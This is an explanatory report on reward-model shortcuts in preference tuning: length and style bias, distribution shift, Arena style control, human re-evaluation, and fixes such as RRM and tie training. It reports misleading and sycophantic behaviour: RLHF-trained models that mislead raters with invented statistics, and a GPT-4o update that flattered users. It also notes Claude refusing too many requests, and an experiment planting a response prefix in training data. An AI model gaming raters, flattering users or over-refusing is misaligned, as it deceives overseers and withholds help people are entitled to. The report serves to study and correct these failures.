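The new source can differ from the old one in many ways, such as topic, language, prompt style and usual answer length. For example, the old source might contain full questions about engineering and the new one terse commands about cooking. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish prompt shifts, where the prompts come from a different distribution, from response shifts, where the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source, such as another model. The people or models that assign the labels can also change, and public datasets often differ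 in all of these ways at once.

Testing on new prompts can fail to expose a shortcut that works just as well on those prompts. Take the earlier example of a reward model that relied on length and scored 75% on a random split. Suppose that its training data consisted of geography questions and that a developer now tests it on cooking questions. If longer answers still win 70% of the time, and the model relies on length as much as before, it scores 75% again.

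Another developer stays with geography questions but collects prompts that ask for brevity, such as "Reply with only the temperature: when does water boil in La Paz?" For these prompts, "88 °C" is better than a full explanation. If longer answers win only 30% of the time, the model's score falls to 48%. This set exposes the shortcut because longer answers are no longer usually labelled better. Moya and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the correlations in their hotel data.

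Before testing any model, developers can check whether a new test set shares the training data's length bias by applying the rule "pick the longer answer" to the new pairs. If the rule picks the preferred answer as often as it did on the training data, they can't use the new set to detect a preference for length. For example, translating every training answer into French changes the words but keeps the lists, and the longer answer in each pair is still longer.

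### Explicit and implicit rewards

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which developers can use to label more pairs without training a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy developers lose by doing this. They trained explicit and implicit rewards on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes or HH-RLHF, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

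Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, both kinds of reward were right on about 77% of familiar pairs. On the other datasets, the explicit rewards averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. Across all the shifts in the study, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at worst. Changing the dataset reduced accuracy much more than the choice of reward did, since even the explicit rewards lost about 10 points.

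Some of that loss probably reflects a change of labeller rather than error, since people labelled HH-RLHF and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and their preferences may differ. Two narrower tests, both on the smallest model, reduce this problem. Lin and colleagues tested a prompt shift by training on comparisons of Reddit summaries and evaluating on comparisons of news summaries, with the same labellers judging both. They tested a response shift by having two versions of Llama 3 write new answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the answers by the original procedure. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

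The difference also affected the trained policy. The team used each kind of reward to label a policy's new answers for two more rounds of DPO, then tested the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, repeated the comparison on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and got more mixed results. Yong Lin worked on both papers. The table gives average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions.

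| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than explicit ones do. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the individual tokens. Making "Yes" a more likely opening can make "Certainly" less likely, so training on one answer can lower the score of another that means the same thing.

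This effect was extreme in a small experiment whose prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing answers, which were always chosen, and four disagreeing answers, which were always rejected. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit reward almost always ranked the disagreeing answer higher. However, with only eight answers in the training data, a model could easily fit the labels by learning the exact words.

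The team also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward does worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, because its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99% of test pairs, although the same model couldn't produce any correct routes.

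The UltraFeedback results less clearly support the argument about wording. Rewording or translating the answers lowered the score of the explicit rewards by 8.7 points and that of the implicit rewards by only 4.4, so the implicit rewards scored lower mainly because they had started lower. The maths results are stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit rewards did little better than chance on RewardBench's maths pairs, while the explicit ones were almost perfect.

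The two papers also report opposite results on maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards in Razin and colleagues' study scored 10 points higher than the explicit rewards on such questions, and did better on them than on familiar pairs. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, the smallest model scored 83% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the explicit reward and 72% with the implicit one. The studies used different sets of models, and Razin and colleagues' average includes a second maths dataset, so it is unclear why the results differ. Developers would need to test which kind of reward works better for a particular shift.

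### Real and synthetic training prompts

Prompts also shift when developers train a policy on model-written prompts and then release it to real users. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They built one preference dataset from real chatbot users' prompts and another from synthetic prompts. For both, the starting model wrote the answers and a 340-billion-parameter reward model labelled them.

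After training the policies with DPO, the team used the same large reward model to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's. They did this on 1,024 held-out real prompts and the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval. The table shows the results with 95% intervals.

| Training prompts | Win rate, real prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Average reward, real prompts | Average reward, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
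| Real | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.600 ± 0.006 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 5.635 ± 0.015 |

Training on real prompts gave a win rate about 3 points higher than training on synthetic prompts when both were tested on held-out real prompts. On AlpacaEval, training on synthetic prompts gave a clearly higher average reward, although the win-rate intervals overlap. The real prompts therefore seem to have helped because they resembled the test prompts, not because they were better in general.

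Sun and colleagues also tried MT-Bench, a popular benchmark in which a language model grades the answers. Its scores fluctuated so much during training that they hardly showed any learning, while the win rate on real prompts was clearly rising. A developer who relied on MT-Bench could have missed both the difference between the two datasets and the effect of training.

The experiment isolates the effect of the prompts well, because the same models wrote and labelled the answers in both datasets. But the model that labelled the training data also judged the test answers, so the results can't show that reward model's biases, as with OpenAI's gold model.

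### Tests kept out of development decisions

Developers can overfit to a test without training on it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good training recipes and measures each with a standard error of one point. The best score will be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. If the team keeps using the same test to choose recipes, it may also favour recipes that suit the test's format.

The team behind the Tülu 3 models checked for overfitting with two sets of evaluations. They used a development set while choosing their data and methods, then used unseen tasks that tested the same core skills to measure how far those choices had overfit. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the final models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had the best average scores on both sets. In maths, however, when the team varied the number of prompts in the preference data, the trends on the development and unseen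 tests indicated that the development process had overfit to the MATH benchmark "to some extent".

In reasoning and coding, the development tests instead understated the benefit of later training. The SFT models scored highest on these tests, but later training still improved performance on the harder unseen tests. A team that looked only at the development scores might have skipped useful training.

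An unseen test loses its value once developers change the training recipe to improve their scores on it, because the test has then become part of development. Unseen tests also detect only what their tasks measure. A set of maths problems won't reveal that a model flatters its users. Wang and colleagues' DPO recipes gave similar average scores on general benchmarks, but the resulting models differed greatly in how they handled harmful requests.

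### What a lower score means

A drop in performance on unfamiliar prompts may mean that the model has learned a shortcut, that the new task is harder, or that people in the new setting want something different. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written reference summary. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train the policy against a reward model.

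| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO did about equally well on news. GRPO had a smaller gap between Reddit and news than DPO because it improved the Reddit summaries much less. The model also had a gap of 29 points before any of this training, so much of DPO's gap is probably there because news is a harder test. These results cast doubt on Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that DPO memorises patterns in the Reddit data, whereas GRPO avoids specialising too much.

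A fairer measure is how much DPO improved on the SFT model it started from. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by about 6 on Reddit and by about 2.5 on news, so some of the improvement was specific to Reddit. The model may have learned a shortcut or what makes a good Reddit summary. The pattern also depends on the model. With OLMo 3, the gap after training on Reddit data alone was about 1 point for DPO and 8 points for GRPO.

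Sometimes a drop in performance appears only when the judge applies the new setting's standards. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. With an ordinary judge, they found almost no drop. But when a user asked whether vegetables under a roast turkey add flavour, one DPO model wrote mostly about sticking, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit the cooking forum, the win rate for this kind of training fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

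A high score on a new topic can also hide an artefact. In another experiment, the researchers trained on news articles, with a larger model's summaries as the chosen answers. DPO's win rate on news rose to 78.5%. About 10% of the trained model's summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human-written ones. The larger model used the template about as often as the trained one. Like Raychev and colleagues' gold model, the judge was given answers to only one prompt at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

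Simple controls can make some explanations less likely. Testing the model from before preference training gives an idea of how hard the new task is. Using the same labellers for both sources, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces differences in taste, although the same person may still want different things from a news summary and a Reddit summary.

Developers can separate all three explanations by combining new prompts with controlled edits. For each new prompt, they prepare two versions of a pair of answers. The more accurate answer is longer in one version and shorter in the other, and the content is otherwise as similar as possible. The model and the same group of people judge both versions. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

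| Reason for the lower score | People's choices | Model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Usually the more accurate answer in both versions | Shift towards whichever answer is longer |
| Harder task | Usually the more accurate answer in both versions | About as many mistakes in both versions |
| Different preference | Change with length | Don't change in the same way |

This comparison tests only one suspected feature. If the model makes about as many mistakes in both versions, the task may be harder, or the model may be relying on something other than length. Developers would then need to repeat the comparison with another feature, such as layout or which model wrote the answer.

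## Re-evaluation by people

New prompts and controlled edits can expose a shortcut, but a developer also needs to know whether the trained policy's answers are better overall. The usual test is to compare them with the starting model's answers and count how often they win. If an AI judge labelled the training data, using it again as the grader is inexpensive, but the developer learns very little from the result.

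Suppose the judge prefers the version with a list 75% of the time when the content is the same, roughly as GPT-4 Turbo did in Zhang and colleagues' edits. If training on the judge's labels has only taught the policy to add lists, the policy will beat the starting model in 75% of comparisons when the judge evaluates them, but in 50% when the evaluators are people who don't care about lists.

A judge from another company would reduce preference leakage, but different judges can have the same fault, so at some point people have to look at the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three judges from three companies, and all of them preferred sycophantic answers more often than people did. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

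### Designing the comparison

Both models should answer the same new prompts with the same settings. The raters shouldn't include anyone who worked on the model or labelled its training data, because the model has already learned the original labellers' preferences.

Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, according to its *FAQ*. Some voters try to identify the models by asking "What is your name?", so the site filters out such conversations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that they account for under 4% of votes. Raters may still recognise a model by its distinctive style and vote for a favourite company.

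The order of the answers should be random. In May 2026, Arena reported that votes collected with a new method, which turns ordinary chats into comparisons, favoured the answer on the left. If each model appears on the left half the time, this bias adds noise but doesn't favour either model.

In longer conversations, the same votes also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a similar pattern in votes from 2025, where two Gemini models did better in later turns if the previous winning answer had come from another Gemini model. A developer can avoid the problem by having people write the earlier turns.

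Raters need enough time and the tools to check facts. A rater comparing the two La Paz answers, for example, should be able to look up the city's altitude. At three minutes each, 385 comparisons take about 19 hours, and at 15 minutes each they take about 96. In those 96 hours, raters could instead make 1,925 three-minute comparisons, which would have a smaller margin of error than 385 quick ones but the same biases.

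Developers should have several people judge at least some of the pairs and report how often they agree. Because two raters choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, a common measure subtracts chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4. A low value may mean that the answers are about equally good or that the instructions are unclear. A high value doesn't prove that the raters are right, since people who all mistake length for effort will agree with one another.

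The required number of comparisons depends on the margin of error for a win rate p, which over n independent comparisons is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin is widest when p is 0.5, where 385 comparisons give ±5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes about 1,540 comparisons. With 385, a measured win rate of 56% is distinguishable from 50%, but if a policy's true win rate is 55%, the developer has only an even chance of measuring a rate distinguishable from 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons.

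These figures assume that each comparison uses a different prompt. If five people judge each of 77 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 385 verdicts are equivalent to about 175 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to ±7 points.

### Correcting win rates for length

Statistical control is a cheaper aid because it uses verdicts the developer already has. It estimates what those verdicts would have been if the two answers had been equally long. The best-known early example was made for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also writes the baseline answers.

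AlpacaEval's creators at first left length uncontrolled, because the people in their data had similar biases. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term )

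The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the prompt term accounts for prompts that suit one of the two better. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an already large length difference has little further effect. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the prompts.

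Researchers tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows each model's win rates against the baseline's standard answers.

| Model | Ordinary, concise | Ordinary, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
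| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

For the first two models, most of the effect of the instruction disappears. For the other two, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrinks by only two or three percentage points. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places and an open Mistral model tuned with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, down eight. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could still be chance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking wasn't corrected for length in that comparison, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did, but doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias.

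A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's poor answers to a few characters and left the good ones whole. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. Less extreme changes can also affect the corrected rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), asking a Llama 3 model for answers of different lengths moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

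### Style control on Arena

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

Each model has one strength, β. The list z contains the style differences between the two answers, and γ contains their weights, which are the same for all models. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their total, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then normalises the result so that the weights are comparable.

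With all four features included, the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one wins 56% of the time. Suppose model A's answers are always one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of votes. Removing the effect of length leaves A with about 54%. Votes between A and B alone couldn't separate length from quality, so γ has to be estimated from comparisons among other models.

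When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The weight for a feature therefore depends on which other features the analyst includes.

The next table shows how four models' overall ranks changed in August 2024. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
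| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini's high rank had surprised people who expected a small model to do worse. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed the rank to the model's distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests. Style control adjusts for style but not for refusals, which none of its four features measures.

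Arena later added emojis and tone to the style features it controls for. Answers that an AI classifier labelled very positive beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the added controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised that Llama version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer.

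Both analyses are observational. LMSYS notes, for example, that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression gives each model a single overall strength, so if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, it attributes some of their quality to length. The correction then lowers the ratings of models that write long answers for good reason. The site proposed randomised trials to address this.

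LMArena found that the style weights stayed fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. By late October 2026, the style-controlled ranking was the default view for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. Arena now corrects for the left-hand and same-company biases in the same way. But it switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there.

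Style control also doesn't prevent developers from choosing models by the votes they get. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that undisclosed private testing, selective reporting and unequal access to data let companies overfit to Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of its facts, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which LMArena puts at 40.9% and the paper at 8.8%. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the public version has enough new votes. The new votes remove the advantage of a lucky test result but not that of a style voters like.

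### When raters can't check the answer

Regression can correct only for measured features, and it is hard to measure how persuasive a false argument is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage from QuALITY, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem from a benchmark called APPS. For each task, people judged the model's outputs on 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 raters for QuALITY were native English speakers recruited online, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 raters for APPS were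 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

The team used two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For APPS, it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

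| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so a developer who measured only approval would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved. Because the last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

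Raters made more mistakes on programs written after RLHF even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the raters in each experiment, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

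After RLHF, the QuALITY models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and their arguments were more consistent. Before RLHF, one argument started in favour of option A and ended in favour of B, which raters noticed easily. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but only the earlier program failed the rater's checks.

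The raters had three minutes, but the QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which takes an ordinary reader around 15 minutes. The raters so had to rely on the model's argument, and in one experiment they did worse than chance. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The experiment therefore shows only how people fail to judge these answers when hurried.

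The size of the effect may also differ in newer and larger models. In the programming experiment, the reward was cruder than a typical reward model, which probably made it easier to exploit. But the Arena experiment used a common source of preference data, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved still rose by more than 23 percentage points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model in public use when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

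The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed the new reward alone.

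Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it.

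OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked at the time. If users give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan, the reward makes such praise more common, and the users in the test approve of it again. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The expert testers had different information. They knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and had spent a long time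 talking to it.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release. However, sycophancy tests can't detect unrelated habits, such as the later mentions of goblins.

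### Giving the second raters better information

Even a large group of raters is likely to repeat the original labellers' mistakes if they are told nothing the labellers didn't know. The extra information they need depends on the suspected artefact.

| Suspected artefact | What a quick comparison leaves out | What the second raters need |
|---|---|---|
| Confident false claims | Whether the facts are right | Reliable sources and time to read them |
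| Agreement with the user | Whether the user is right | No stake in the user's opinion, and an independently checked answer |
| Padding | Whether the extra text adds anything | A list, written in advance, of what the answer should cover |
| Repeated phrases | How the model answers other prompts | A batch of its answers to read together |
| Pleasant but bad advice | What happens if the user follows it | A later follow-up with the user |

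Developers can test whether extra information changes raters' judgements by randomly assigning raters to compare the same pairs of responses with or without it. If the policy wins 60% of comparisons made without the information but only 50% of those made with it, its apparent advantage depended on something raters couldn't check without the information.

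## Corrections, and checking that they worked

When a check finds a shortcut, a developer can correct the training data, the training objective or the reward model. OpenAI filtered data and changed the reward to reduce its models' mentions of goblins, but it already knew which words to look for. Some corrections to the data can be made without a list of suspected shortcuts.

### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

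An answer's length is the same whichever prompt it is paired with, but its quality depends on what the user asked. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use this difference to build extra training pairs. For each prompt, they combine its two answers with the four answers to two other prompts drawn at random. These six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and they mark it as chosen. In the remaining six, neither answer belongs, and they label the pair a tie.

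Under the La Paz prompt, for example, even "At 100 °C" is labelled better than a long, well-formatted burger recipe, while under the burger prompt the recipe is labelled better. So neither length, layout nor any other feature unrelated to the prompt predicts the label in the new pairs.

Most of these pairs are too easy to teach a model much. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The new pairs dilute the artefact but don't remove it, because the original pairs are still in the data and the longer answer is the chosen one in about 60% of them. The paper's claim that a model trained on this data has no causal link from artefact to label is therefore too strong.

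The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on each dataset to produce two reward models. They then used the reward models to select answers from the same Gemma model or to train on its answers. The table compares the results on AlpacaEval, with the ordinary reward model's figure first and RRM's second.

| Use of the reward model | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
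|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 answers | 36.9% → 47.7% | 50.1% → 53.2% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 answers | 40.5% → 62.8% | 57.6% → 63.0% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% → 52.5% | 41.1% → 43.3% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

The uncorrected win rates rose by only 2 to 5 points, so the main improvement is that the answers did slightly better while being about 30–40% shorter. RRM also held up better when choosing from more answers. Going from 8 answers to 64 raised its length-corrected win rate by 15 points, compared with less than 4 points for the ordinary model.

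On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose 14 points on the hard chat questions but fell 4 points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and code. The ties may also do some harm there, because they train the model not to prefer correct working when it appears under the wrong prompt, even though the working is still correct.

The team also added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to select answers with the prefix. RRM did so less, even though its training did not specify which phrase to ignore.

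These results came mostly from the comparisons between relevant and irrelevant answers, and the ties contributed little. Without the ties, the length-corrected win rate after DPO was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher. Neither kind of pair deals with artefacts that depend on the prompt, such as sycophancy.

### Ties between two relevant answers

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which uses pairs of answers that both fit the prompt and are equally good but differ in an artefact. A coin toss decides which answer to mark as chosen. A developer can add these pairs to the ordinary ones and run DPO without changing the loss.

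The two-feature example shows why random labels help. Take the raters who chose the longer answer 54% of the time, which gave length a weight of 0.08 and quality a weight of 0.16. Now add one tie for every ordinary pair, with no difference in quality and a difference of +1 or −1 in length. Because the labels are random, the ties add nothing to μ, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. But they do add to Σ, where the length term rises from 1 to 2. The equations for the two weights become

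quality weight + 0.5 × length weight = 0.20

0.5 × quality weight + 2 × length weight = 0.16

The length weight falls to about 0.034 and the quality weight rises to about 0.18. More ties continue the trend.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Length weight | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.197 |

Ties also shrink a bias toward shorter answers. For the raters who chose the longer answer only half the time, one tie per pair moves the length weight from −0.13 to −0.06. A length penalty would make that weight more negative.

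In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size, differed as much as possible. With ties in the training data, accuracy stayed at 92% on new pairs from the same source. It rose from 74% to 83% on pairs in which the experimenters had suppressed the correlation between those attributes and value, and from 64% to 87% on pairs in which they had reversed it. If the paper uses its mixing parameter as defined, ties made up 70% of the training data. In the experiment with scrambled features, where ties made up a quarter of the data, the gap in accuracy between pairs where the artefacts helped and pairs where they misled the model fell from about 70 points to 45.

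Ties are easy to make for hotels because the experimenters know what each hotel is worth. With real answers, a developer has to edit a known artefact without changing the answer's quality, edit several suspected ones, or fall back on mismatched prompts, as RRM does. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties automatically.

### Choosing which ties to use

A pair of answers labelled as a tie is not worth training on if the model already scores them equally, because the label changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that the size of the training update from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The update is zero when m is 0, 46% of its maximum when m is 1, and 91% when m is 3.

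Under the simpler of their two selection rules, they train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure m for every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. They then train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. The other rule also estimates which way each tie would move the model, since some ties increase its reliance on artefacts. That estimate requires gradients and a set of test ties, whereas the simpler rule uses only the model's probabilities.

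They tested both rules on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One task used hotels. In the other, the safer of two answers was always right and usually had more emojis during training. Each tie in that task compared a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The table shows accuracy after the correlations reversed, with 500 ties in each case.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
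|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 chosen at random, and the simple rule matched the more resource-intensive one. On emojis, the simple rule did better.

In these experiments, every candidate pair really was a tie, or very close to one. In ordinary data, a model may score two supposedly equal answers far apart because one of them is better. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps would then select those wrongly labelled as ties, and training on them would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality. A developer would need people to check a sample of the selected ties, not just of the whole pool.

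### Penalties and new weights

The quickest correction leaves the data alone and subtracts points for length from the reward. Its weakness is that the penalty per word is the same whether the user wanted a single number or a full explanation. A more elaborate method, ODIN, trains a reward model to score quality and length separately. In the RRM team's comparison, the policy trained with ODIN wrote the shortest answers, at 1,559 characters. Its length-corrected win rate was 48.3%, between those of the policies trained with the ordinary reward model and with RRM.

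*Patterning in Practice* describes a way to change the weight of each existing training pair. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on the Skywork data, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the data well. If the versions that do better on one training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should raise accuracy on those comparisons. They call the estimated effect of changing a pair's weight on this accuracy the pair's susceptibility.

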